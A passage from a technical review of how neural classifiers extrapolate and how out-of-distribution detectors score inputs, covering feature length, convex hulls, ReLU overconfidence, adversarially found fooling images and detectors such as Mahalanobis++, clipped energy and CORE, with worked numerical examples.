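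Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a similar limit for models that predict quantities. Suppose that two functions differ by ε on average over the region that the training data cover, in the root-mean-square sense, and that the n observations have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For any test that tries to identify the true function from those data, the chance of being right is, for at least one of the two functions, no more than:

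Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. If ε is 1% of σ and there are 100 observations, the limit is 52%. With a million observations it would be almost 100%, so this argument applies only when the difference is too small to detect reliably given the noise and the amount of data. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data to check a model fitted to the rest, is subject to the same limit.

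Their experiments show how much the choice can matter. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are similar between 1 and 2, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. When the data came from x² with some noise, a straight-line fit to the logarithms of both x and y had an average error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A straight-line fit to x and the logarithm of y had an error above 9,999% there, although its error on the training interval was also 3.2%. When the data came from the exponential, the second fit did better, with an error of 12.8% against 99.8% for the first.

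Aguilar and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish tumour images from normal ones, using images of stained tissue from three hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.998 on images from the same hospitals but 0.754 on images from another hospital, which used a different staining protocol. Adjusting every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the AUROC for the other hospital to 0.984. A random colour adjustment of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631.

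These results support choosing features based on knowledge of the source, but that knowledge has to be fairly complete. In another experiment, using the correct features for only some of four interacting inputs gave larger errors than using the raw inputs.

Aguilar and colleagues suggest choosing between models by their errors on data just beyond the training region. In 300 trials with data from a sine curve, this method always chose the right features, while cross-validation did so 81.3% of the time. The method is harder to apply to classifiers, because it is hard to estimate log-odds from labels when the log-odds are already large. In the running example, a developer could collect more points with x₁ between 5 and 6, but they would almost certainly all belong to class A, whether the true log-odds there were 30 or 10.

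Any prediction beyond the data requires assumptions. King and Zeng's work on model dependence is based on this point, and Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, trace it back to research from 1977. Many methods make such assumptions implicitly. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) gives the example of tree ensembles, which extend a constant value beyond the data. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, extend their outermost linear pieces indefinitely, according to *Exactness at Inference* (2026).

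Extrapolation can be reliable under strong enough assumptions. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere they are defined. For certain classes of these functions, the error outside the training distribution shrinks towards zero at a known rate, even when the shift is large. *Progression* (2024) instead makes assumptions about the tails of the inputs and the outcome, and specifies how far beyond the data its predictions remain reliable.

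### Feature length as a sign of a clear case

To find out whether real networks give clearer inputs larger log-odds, one can look at the length of their feature vectors. If the log-odds have no constant term, they equal:

a · x = ‖a‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the feature vector and the direction a. Doubling a feature vector's length without changing its direction doubles its log-odds. But length alone is only a rough guide to the log-odds. The sideways input has length 5 and the centre of class A has length 3, but both have log-odds of 18.

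Most of the evidence comes from face recognition, where each person is a class. These systems usually compare only the directions of feature vectors, so length can carry other information. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to use length to measure how easy a face is to recognise. The training rewards long features but requires them to lie closer in angle to the centre of the right class. The paper proves that the best feature length for a face under this rule increases as its direction gets closer to its own class and further from the others.

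They then divided 100,000 face images into eight groups by feature length and averaged the faces in each group. The averages became more detailed as length increased. Images with lengths around 15 showed no face or a very noisy one. As length increased from 20 to 40, the faces changed from blurred, hidden or side-on to frontal and distinctive. Discarding the faces with the shortest features also reduced recognition errors more than discarding faces by any of six other quality measures.

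This relationship depends on how the network is trained. When Meng and colleagues trained a network with the ordinary softmax, feature length was almost unrelated to how well the network classified a face. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) reports that training with a required margin between classes did produce a relationship, without explicitly rewarding length. Across 1,534 training images, the correlation between feature length and an automatic image quality score was 0.52. At every stage of training, feature length correlated more strongly with quality than the probability of the correct class did.

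A long feature may still not be useful. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared AdaFace's feature lengths with three estimates of how useful an image is for recognising the person. Usefulness increased with length among poor images but decreased with length among good ones. This matters for inputs clearer than the training data, because length stops being a reliable sign of usefulness among good images. It is also a reason not to extend MagFace's result to features longer than those it was tested on.

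Other studies also found exceptions. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation* (2023) reports that, on very low-resolution images, MagFace gave low scores to several high-quality faces. *AFID* (2026) applied MagFace's training method to fingermarks, the prints people leave on surfaces. Public training data contain few fingermarks, which made the embedding's length a weaker sign of quality, so the system adds a second score trained on ratings from ten examiners.

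The length of a feature vector can also reflect how common an input is. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks that learn without labels by giving altered copies of an image feature vectors that point in similar directions. Each training step moves a feature vector at right angles to itself, which makes it longer, so frequent kinds of input end up with longer vectors. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, new images from the same collection had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, had much shorter ones.

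The two explanations predict different feature lengths for an input like the outward one. Its features should be unusually long if length measures how strongly an input shows its class, but short if length measures how often similar inputs appeared in training, because such inputs are rare. Draganov and colleagues say it is an open question what theoretical limits connect length to accuracy or to dissimilarity from the training data.

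An OOD score based on distance might reject a clear case because its features are long. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that feature length correlated strongly with the OOD score from Mahalanobis distance in an image network. When the researchers halved the length of the OOD features without changing their direction, the score classified all of them as in-distribution.

### Distance from the hull and accuracy

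Yousefzadeh's experiments also tested whether distance to the hull affects a classifier's answers. Every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the training hull in feature space, but 78.3% of them were closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. One photograph of a cat, for example, was 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the nearest boundary.

Moving every test image's feature vector to the nearest point of the hull did not change the accuracy, although doing the same in pixel space did. The part of a feature vector that put it outside the hull therefore had little effect on these classifications, as we would expect if most records are in directions that the classifier ignores. The test images came from the same source as the training data, so the result may not hold for larger shifts.

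An input can even move closer to the hull as it becomes misclassified. Yousefzadeh made a small, deliberate change to one test image so that the network misclassified it as an airplane. The change reduced the image's distance from the hull from 0.85 to 0.64. The warning sign was its distance from the nearest decision boundary, which fell from 2.49 to 0.0001.

In other cases, the image was both far from the hull and close to a decision boundary. A photograph of a bird with parallel wires above and below it was 2.14 from the hull and 0.37 from a boundary. After Yousefzadeh removed the wires, these distances became 0.61 and 1.23. The wires were unfamiliar and also made the image harder to classify.

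O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, predict a network's accuracy on unlabeled images from a new source. They divide the feature space into regions and record how often the network was right in each. They describe the tested part of each region as a convex hull, but it is a bounding box on a few selected features. The method reports the outcome as unknown for new images outside these boxes. This avoids assuming that the network is wrong on those images, but it doesn't identify which of them are clear cases.

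It may be more useful to distinguish inputs that go further in a direction where the training data already vary from inputs that use a new direction. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) describes each input by how the network's output would change if its parameters changed slightly. In the paper's experiments, failures to extrapolate were associated with inputs whose descriptions needed directions missing from the training data. If only the last layer is trained, this description is essentially the feature vector. The outward input then needs no new direction, because the training points already vary along x₁. An input with a nonzero third feature would need a new direction if that feature was zero throughout training, and the training data would give no information about how to weight that feature.

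## Undeserved confidence outside the data, and unfamiliar inputs inside it

The running example's classifier is right to be almost certain about the outward input, because it has learned the true log-odds. Ordinary neural networks also become almost certain far from their training data, whether or not the true log-odds justify it. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a very common kind of network. They argue that a classifier should never be confident where it has seen no data.

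### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α:

1. As long as the same units stay positive, the network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant. Each pattern of positive and negative units applies in one convex region with flat sides. A finite network has finitely many patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions.
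2. The points αx form a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a convex region and come back, because the region would have to contain everything in between. With finitely many regions to cross, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α[v(k) · x] + a(k), where v(k) and a(k) are fixed. The log-odds for class k against class j are therefore α[v(k) − v(j)] · x + a(k) − a(j).
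4. For the class with the largest v(k) · x, these log-odds grow without limit against every rival, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The last step fails only if two classes tie for the largest v(k) · x. If no region gives two classes identical weights, such ties occur in a negligible share of directions. In the running example, they occur on the line x₁ = 0, where the log-odds are zero at any distance from the origin. Along every other ray from the origin, confidence approaches 100% with distance.

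The theorem doesn't establish whether the winning class is the right one. In the running example, the original classifier and the one whose log-odds turn downwards at x₁ = 5.5 fit the training data almost equally well, and a small ReLU network can compute either of them exactly. At x₁ = 10, the log-odds for A are 60 under the original and −19 under the other. Both classifiers therefore give their predicted class a probability close to 1, but only the original's confidence in A is justified.

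Hein and colleagues also measured how far out an input has to be for a network to reach 99.9% confidence, by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor. Pixel values have an upper limit, so most of the resulting images were not valid, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. They therefore also cut the values back to the valid range and counted how many images still received more than 95% confidence.

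They propose training the network to have low confidence on noise. Half of each training batch consists of smoothed noise images. For each one, a search changes every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. Training then lowers the network's confidence on the changed image.

| Training data | Typical factor, ordinary training | Typical factor, noise training | Still above 95%, ordinary training | Still above 95%, noise training |
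|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Noise training barely affected accuracy but lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, average confidence stayed at 76%.

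Some classifiers do become unsure far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, tend towards equal probabilities for all classes. This meets their requirement but gives a poor answer for the outward input. Suppose each class's logit is 18 × exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the class centre. The log-odds at the centre of A are then 18, as before, but at (7,0) they are 0.006. The classifier gives B a chance of almost 50%, when the true chance is practically zero. A classifier that is always unsure outside its data avoids confident errors there, but it also can't give confident correct answers.

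### Ensembles and smoother units

Many developers train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied what happens to ReLU networks when a single feature grows without limit. All four measures of uncertainty they considered, including softmax confidence and two measures of disagreement, settle at fixed values. This holds for ensembles as well as single networks, provided that the feature affects every logit in the last linear region the input enters. Their plots for a simple dataset of two interlocking crescents show large, open-ended areas of constant certainty.

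Ulmer and Cinà's theorem shows that these measures stop responding to distance, but it does not show that every ensemble is overconfident. An ensemble of the two classifiers above would settle at 50% for each class far out along x₁, with its members disagreeing as much as possible. In the crescent test, an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had less uniform areas of certainty. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the value these measures settle at depends on the members' diversity.

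They also left open whether the result extends to GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in language models. *Exactness at Inference* provides a partial answer. The researchers trained 15 GELU networks to reproduce x² between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other, but these 14 networks grew on both because they contained units facing each way. The networks predicted quantities rather than classes, but logits built from the same units can grow in the same way.

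The outermost linear pieces are sometimes correct. According to *Exactness at Inference*, a ReLU network can extrapolate exactly if the true function is piecewise linear and the training data include all its bends. For example, a network trained on both sides of zero can learn |x| and extend it almost without error, but one trained on three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth can't predict the other 47 because their bends aren't in the training data.

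Another experiment in the same paper used a wave whose frequency changed with distance from a centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Ensembles were confidently wrong on those questions, but distance-based scores rated them as the most uncertain.

### Inputs found by search

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that would get high scores. They used evolutionary algorithms, which keep random changes that raise the score, and gradient ascent, which calculates the change that raises it fastest. They found images that people could not recognise but that networks classified with 99.99% confidence, such as white noise labelled as a lion.

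A network is trained to separate lions from the other classes on its list, not to check whether an image shows any of them. A search for a high "lion" score can therefore strengthen whatever counts towards "lion" without producing a lion. Random noise is rarely as effective because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose raising any of an image's 3,072 colour values by a fixed amount moves the log-odds equally far, up for some values and down for others. If every value changes by that amount in a random direction, the combined effect is typically about √3,072, or 55, times that of one change. A search that chooses each direction to raise the log-odds produces 3,072 times the effect of one change, about 55 times as much as random noise.

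Hein and colleagues found a similar contrast in real networks. Their ordinary MNIST network had an average confidence of 46% on noise images, but 100% after a search changed each pixel by up to 0.3. The AUROC for detecting the noise by its low confidence fell from 0.998 to 0.031, so the network was nearly always more confident about the optimised noise than about real digits. Training a CIFAR-10 network on noise without the search step lowered its confidence on ordinary noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its confidence on optimised noise was still 98.5%.

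A search limited to random inputs gives a different result. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, generated about 134 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. For each digit, they looked at the five patterns that a digit classifier was most confident about. These were noisy, but all had features that resembled the digits.

An optimised image could have exactly the feature vector (7,0), and no test that uses only the features could then distinguish it from a clear case of class A. The right response depends on how often each kind of input arrives. Under the running example's training distribution, about 1.6 in 100,000 inputs have an x₁ above 7. If one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker who always pushes x₁ above 7, about 98% of the inputs in that region are attacks, and the hull test correctly rejects them. If there is no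 attacker and a new source produces genuine class A inputs around (7,0), the test rejects easy cases.

A confidence threshold doesn't stop such attacks, because the search raises the confidence score that the threshold checks. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) tested this defence and found that rejecting inputs with low softmax probabilities helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

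Ordinary photographs can have the same effect. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes, chosen because a network confidently assigned them to one of those classes. A companion collection, ImageNet-A, contains objects from those classes. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ImageNet-A's creators ran a standard network on users' photographs and deleted those it classified correctly or with low confidence. After some manual filtering, 7,500 images remained.

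Filtering of this kind is also a search, though only among existing photographs, so the collections show that confident errors occur on unaltered images but not how common they are. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) finds that new categories closely resembling the training categories tend to receive high confidence, and calls this the "familiarity trap". A cat–dog classifier is therefore more likely to give high confidence to a wolf than to an airplane.

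### Why unfamiliar objects often move inward

Most unfamiliar images don't come from a search, and classifiers tend to be less confident about them than about familiar ones. To explain this, Pearce and colleagues worked out where an input's features must fall for low confidence to reveal that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose a user flags any input on which the classifier is less confident than on 95% of the training data. In the running example, this rule flags the strip where x₁ lies between about −1.36 and 1.36, which includes the midpoint but not the outward or sideways input. A similar rule based on density would flag all three.

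Unfamiliar images often fall in the low-confidence region because the network's filters respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An image without those features produces weaker responses or unusual combinations of them. Where these images fall also depends on how the final layer's weights are arranged. When Pearce and colleagues fixed those weights in poor arrangements, a digit classifier kept its accuracy of around 99.5% but became much worse at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

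They then estimated how much different causes contribute when confidence fails as an OOD score, as it sometimes does. They trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as OOD data. A score based on the softmax probabilities averaged an AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for one based on the density of the features. They attributed this 4.2-percentage-point gap to confident extrapolation and to ambiguous training images that made low confidence less informative. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect score to feature overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features.

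The losses from extrapolation and overlap varied between datasets. On the clothing dataset, extrapolation accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The estimate for overlap also includes any error in the density model. Both scores were at least 0.995 for a network pre-trained on ImageNet and tested on five other datasets, though those datasets may also have been easier to tell apart.

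Pearce and colleagues question how relevant the ReLU theorem is to images. Multiplying the pixel values of a handwritten digit makes it brighter, and they ask whether a brighter digit should count as OOD. Scaling strengthens a pattern already in the image, whereas an unfamiliar object usually lacks that pattern.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the best detectors of new objects work by registering the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the known classes activated about ten features above a chosen threshold, while images from the new classes activated about six. In a two-dimensional plot, the known classes formed six clusters around the edge and the new images were mostly in the middle. Such plots can distort positions, but that doesn't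 affect the count of active features.

Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed, to find those that responded to objects rather than backgrounds. They then compared new objects with known ones. For the new object with the lowest score, the largest logit was about 7.5 below the average for known objects. Features whose presence normally supports the class accounted for 6.2 of this difference. Across 857 images of new objects, these features explained almost all the variation in the score.

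The hypothesis also predicts errors. Hiding part of a known object should make it look new, and blurring known objects did reduce the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. An image containing both a known and a new object should pass as familiar, because the known object activates the usual features. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) builds on this work and warns that methods based only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies caused by new features.

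Distance from the training data detects new objects poorly when they lie closer to the center of that data. On the CIFAR-10 split, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the largest logit. The largest logit also gives the right result for the outward input.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a related pattern in networks' predictions. As inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, this answer is the share of each class in the training data.

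They tested eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches of objects and reviews by new customers, with three training objectives. They measured each shift by how easily a simple classifier could distinguish the new inputs from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the predictions were to the constant. The test on reviews favoured their hypothesis, because they strengthened the shift by keeping only reviews that the network misclassified, and wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence.

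The explanation again involves weaker features. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller values in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants had more influence on the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

Developers can use this drift to make a system cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct CIFAR-10 answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always choosing the same one of the ten classes earns −3.5 on average, so a system that acts on the best constant prediction declines. As noise increased, the network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier, which cannot decline, kept answering.

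Digits altered by a search to mislead the classifier were an exception, because they produced larger features and moved its predictions further from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age, which gave higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The noise strengthened a familiar feature without changing anyone's true age, and unlike the changes to the digits, it had not been optimised to do so.

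*Exactness at Inference* accepts that the drift and the ReLU theorem each hold in their own settings. It suggests that high-dimensional inputs, bounded outputs and normalisation layers, which rescale values inside a network, help explain the drift. Normalisation can't be essential, because Kang and colleagues saw the drift without it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A simpler difference is that the theorem is about scaling an input up, which preserves its pattern, while rotation and most kinds of noise disrupt it.

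Late in training, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, which researchers call neural collapse. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that feature vectors from different classes then have similar lengths, so an unusually short one could be a sign of an OOD input. But *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing the clusters to be tighter made OOD detection worse, possibly because a network that keeps only the differences between its classes discards the information that would set a new object apart.

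The role of collapse is still disputed. A 2022 study by Haas and colleagues found that rescaling feature vectors to the same length improved OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* describes this rescaling as making collapse happen earlier, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes it as partly correcting the harm from collapse.

### Gaps inside the hull

A test for inputs far from the centre of the data can miss objects that move toward the centre. The midpoint input is inside the pooled hull and has a leverage of about 0.005, the lowest possible value for 200 training points. The hull and leverage tests therefore both classify it as familiar, although its two possible classes are equally likely.

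In high dimensions, most unfamiliar inputs and most ordinary ones both lie outside the hull. With 50,000 Gaussian training points in 512 dimensions, an input can usually be inside only if its distance from the centre is less than about a fifth of the typical distance. A developer who flags only inputs unusually far from the hull would still miss many that have moved towards the centre, because this generally brings them closer to the hull.

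Seth Herd describes a gap of this kind in *Broadening the training set for alignment*. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three and five tines, then receives one with four. Herd compares this gap to a lake, because training data mostly surround the new fork but none are close to it in number of tines. If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with two or six is in a "bay", because the training data surround it in most respects but not in one that matters. Herd, who spent about two decades in a lab that built neural networks as models of the brain, expects networks to make more mistakes there.

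If one feature counts tines and the others stay the same, a four-tined fork is the average of a three-tined and a five-tined one, so it is inside the hull. Suppose the log-odds for "fork" are 10 with three tines and 12 with five. A linear classifier must give 11 with four, so it can't be unsure about four tines when it is sure about three and five. That confidence is deserved for a four-tined fork, but the classifier would be just as confident about an object from none of its classes that had the same features. A real network may have no feature that counts tines, and its earlier layers could place the four-tined fork somewhere other than between the other two.

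The same rule gives log-odds of 13 for a six-tined fork, which is outside the hull, and that confidence may well be justified. But it gives 37 for a comb with 30 teeth, if the comb's other features resemble a fork's. At some point more tines stop being evidence for a fork, and we can't locate that point from training data with three to five tines.

### Inside or outside, deserved or undeserved

Confidence can be deserved or undeserved both inside and outside the hull, and the table gives an example of each combination. The table leaves out the midpoint because the classifier isn't confident there.

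| Position | Confidence | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the hull | deserved | The outward input, from a source where features and classes are related as in training | Class A, with about a 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ chance of B |
| Outside the hull | undeserved | Noise that a search has optimised until its features are (7,0) | Neither class |
| Inside the hull | deserved | A four-tined fork whose features lie between those of three- and five-tined forks | Fork |
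| Inside the hull | undeserved | An unlisted object whose features are (3,0), the centre of class A | Neither class |

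## Scoring a single input in a learned feature space

Hull membership does not show whether a classifier's confidence is justified. Most detectors instead compute an OOD score for each input and compare it with a threshold, which developers often set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. Depending on the score, an unusually clear example of a class can be rated as more or less likely to be OOD.

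### Six scores and three inputs

Six quantities recur in published detectors, alone or in combination. In the notation used here, z(k) is the logit of class k, μ(k) is the mean of its training features, and S is the covariance shared by the classes.

- Confidence is the largest softmax probability.
- Energy is log [exp z(1) + … + exp z(K)], where K is the number of classes.
- Mahalanobis distance, in this setting, runs to the nearest class mean. It is the smallest value over k of √[(x − μ(k))ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ(k))].
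- Nearest-neighbour distance runs to the closest training point in feature space, or to the tenth closest, say.
- Feature length is ‖x‖.
- The angle θ to a class mean satisfies cos θ = x · μ(k) / (‖x‖ ‖μ(k)‖).

The table applies them to the running example. The third column gives the limit that 95% of ordinary inputs meet. The nearest-neighbour figures are for a typical draw of the training data.

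| Score | Suspicious if | 95% limit | Outward (7,0) | Sideways (3,4) | Midpoint (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds for the predicted class | small | 8.1 | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Confidence | low | 0.9997 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 |
| Energy | low | 4.1 | 21 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | large | 2.4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | large | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
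| Feature length | short | 1.6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Angle to class mean | wide | 41° | 0° | 53° | undefined |

Both distances reject the outward and sideways inputs and give them the same value. Both are smallest for the midpoint, the only input whose class is in doubt. Confidence, energy and length accept the outward and sideways inputs and rank the outward one as more familiar. Only the angle accepts the outward input and rejects the sideways one.

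In practice, confidence often can't rank the two inputs. Many networks use single-precision arithmetic, in which both probabilities round to exactly 1, while the log-odds remain 42 and 18. Energy also distinguishes the inputs, but it depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit raises the energy by 10 but doesn't change any probability.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, describe energy as provably aligned with the density of the inputs. That holds if one defines the density as proportional to the exponential of the energy. In the running example this is impossible, because the exponential grows without limit along x₁ and cannot have a total probability of one. The true relation there is:

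log p(x) = energy − ½‖x‖² + constant

Energy minus half the squared length is 21 − 24.5 = −3.5 for the outward input, 9 − 12.5 = −3.5 for the sideways input, and 4.5 at the centre of class A. Energy alone omits the squared-length term that makes the outward input improbable.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces distance with a count of the features that fall outside their training range. It fits a separate box to each cluster of training points in the predicted class and keeps the lowest count. With one box for class A and no rescaling of the features, all three test inputs would typically score 1, because each is out of range in one feature. The count doesn't reflect how far out of range that feature is or whether its value favours the class.

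### Discarding feature length

Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. In high dimensions, feature vectors drawn from such a Gaussian have nearly equal lengths, close to √(tr S + ‖μ‖²), where tr S is the total variance and μ is the class mean. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* reports that the feature lengths of an ImageNet classifier varied far more than this, both within and between classes. Because short feature vectors receive small distances, the detector often misclassified single-colour pictures, which produce weak activations, as in-distribution.

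The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its own length, when estimating the means and covariance and again when scoring a new input. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD collections, using a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. Normalising cut the average miss rate, the share of OOD images that pass the threshold, from 42.5% to 34.9%. Energy averaged 53.0% and nearest neighbours 48.9%. The normalised score had the lowest miss rate of 16 detectors on 30 of the 44 networks.

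Out of 17 synthetic noise tests, the unnormalised distance failed 5 with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third, while the normalised distance failed none with any of them. But normalising made the average result worse on three of the 44 networks. Two of those three were transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian would give, so there was little to correct.

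In the running example, normalising bends class A into an arc around (1,0). The arc's mean is about (0.94, 0), with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.33 in the first and second coordinates. The outward input moves to (1,0), and its Mahalanobis distance falls from 4 to 0.6. The sideways input moves to (0.6, 0.8) and its distance stays at 4.0, so the two inputs now have different distances, whereas before normalising they had the same one.

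But normalising also moves the input (0.1, 0) to (1, 0), giving it the same distance of 0.6. Its log-odds are only 0.6, which leaves B a 35% chance. Before normalising, its distance was 2.9 and it failed the test. Discarding length therefore removes the penalty for showing a class strongly, but it also removes the evidence that an input hardly shows the class. A developer who normalises should keep a separate check on the logits. The earlier evidence from face recognition suggests that length can indicate how clear an input is.

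### Clipping extreme features

Zhu and colleagues distrusted large features for a different reason, supposing that a classifier handles extreme values badly because such values are rare in training. Their method clips each feature to within λ standard deviations of its mean, then computes the energy from the clipped features. It needs no extra data, because many networks contain batch normalisation layers that already store the means and standard deviations.

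With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping reduced the energy score's average miss rate over four OOD collections from 58.2% to 27.1%. ReAct, an earlier method that only caps large values, reached 32.2%. Zhu and colleagues work out the trade-off in choosing λ for Gaussian features. At λ = 1, clipping cuts a feature's variance to 52% of the original. Capping the upper end lowers the feature's average by about 8% of a standard deviation. Smaller values of λ reduce the variance further but distort the features more.

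In the running example, x₁ has a standard deviation of about 3.2 across both classes. Clipping at λ = 1 moves the outward input to (3.2, 0) and lowers its log-odds from 42 to 19, which still passes the energy test easily. About 44% of class A lies beyond x₁ = 3.2, and all of those inputs now have the same log-odds, so the clearest case is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Optimised noise at (7, 0) also still passes after clipping. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that clipping loses information that could matter in real use.

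### Along and across the classifier's directions

The reason Mahalanobis distance ties the outward and sideways inputs becomes clear if one splits the displacement from the class mean into two parts. Let δ = x − μ(A), and let a be the direction in which the log-odds for A increase. After rescaling the features so that their covariance is the identity, Pythagoras's theorem gives:

D² = s² + r²,  with s = (a · δ) / √(aᵀSa)

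Here s is the displacement along the classifier's direction and r is the size of the displacement perpendicular to it. The outward input has s = 4 and r = 0, the sideways input has s = 0 and r = 4, and the midpoint has s = −3 and r = 0. Squaring s discards its sign, so extra evidence for class A counts against an input as much as equal evidence for class B.

A detector can keep the sign of s, for example by rejecting an input if s is below −1.96 or r is above 2.24. Each condition rejects 2.5% of ordinary class A inputs, so the false-alarm rate is about 5%. This rule rejects the sideways input and the midpoint and accepts the outward input. Accepting the outward input assumes that the true log-odds keep rising along a, which is false if class B is much wider than class A.

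With many classes, there may be no directions left over. The log-odds between 1,000 classes can depend on up to 999 directions, and a common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, has only 768 features. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, therefore split each feature vector along the weight vector of the predicted class alone:

x = x∥ + x⊥,  with x∥ = [(x · w) / ‖w‖²] w

The CORE paper describes x⊥ as everything the classifier discards. But with several classes, x⊥ has no effect only on the predicted class's logit and can still affect the others. The paper's experiments show that x⊥ tends to point in a direction typical of the class for genuine class members, and less so for OOD inputs. CORE measures the cosine of the angle between x⊥ and this direction, rescales both the cosine and the energy by their spread in the training data, and adds them.

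Suppose every input in the running example has a third feature, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, that the classifier ignores. An ordinary input's x⊥ then points roughly along the third axis, with a cosine above 0.92 in 95% of cases. The outward input, now (7,0,5), has a cosine of 1 and high energy, so CORE accepts it. The sideways input, now (3,4,5), has a cosine of 0.78, which is about 7 standard deviations below the average.

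The sum doesn't always flag an input when only one part is abnormal, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The input (10,4,5) has the same abnormal cosine, but its energy is 7 standard deviations above average, so its total equals that of an average input. A search that raises the logits could exploit this. A soft minimum comes closer to flagging an input when either part is abnormal, but it scored slightly worse in their tests, with an average AUROC of 0.838 against 0.849 for the sum. Their OOD collections were not designed to contain inputs with extreme energy, so the tests provide little evidence about that risk.

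*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a related correction. Its original score was the length of the part of a feature vector outside the subspace of the training features, which can be large just because the whole vector is long. In the paper's illustration, an ordinary input scores 0.5 and an OOD input scores 0.3, although the OOD input should score higher. Dividing by the vector's total length gives the sine of its angle to the subspace, and the scores become 0.05 and 0.71. On OOD data similar to the training data, this change raised AUROC by 0.160 to 0.178 with every network tested. Under the new score, a longer x₁ would make the outward input look more familiar, but it would also hide a larger displacement across the subspace.

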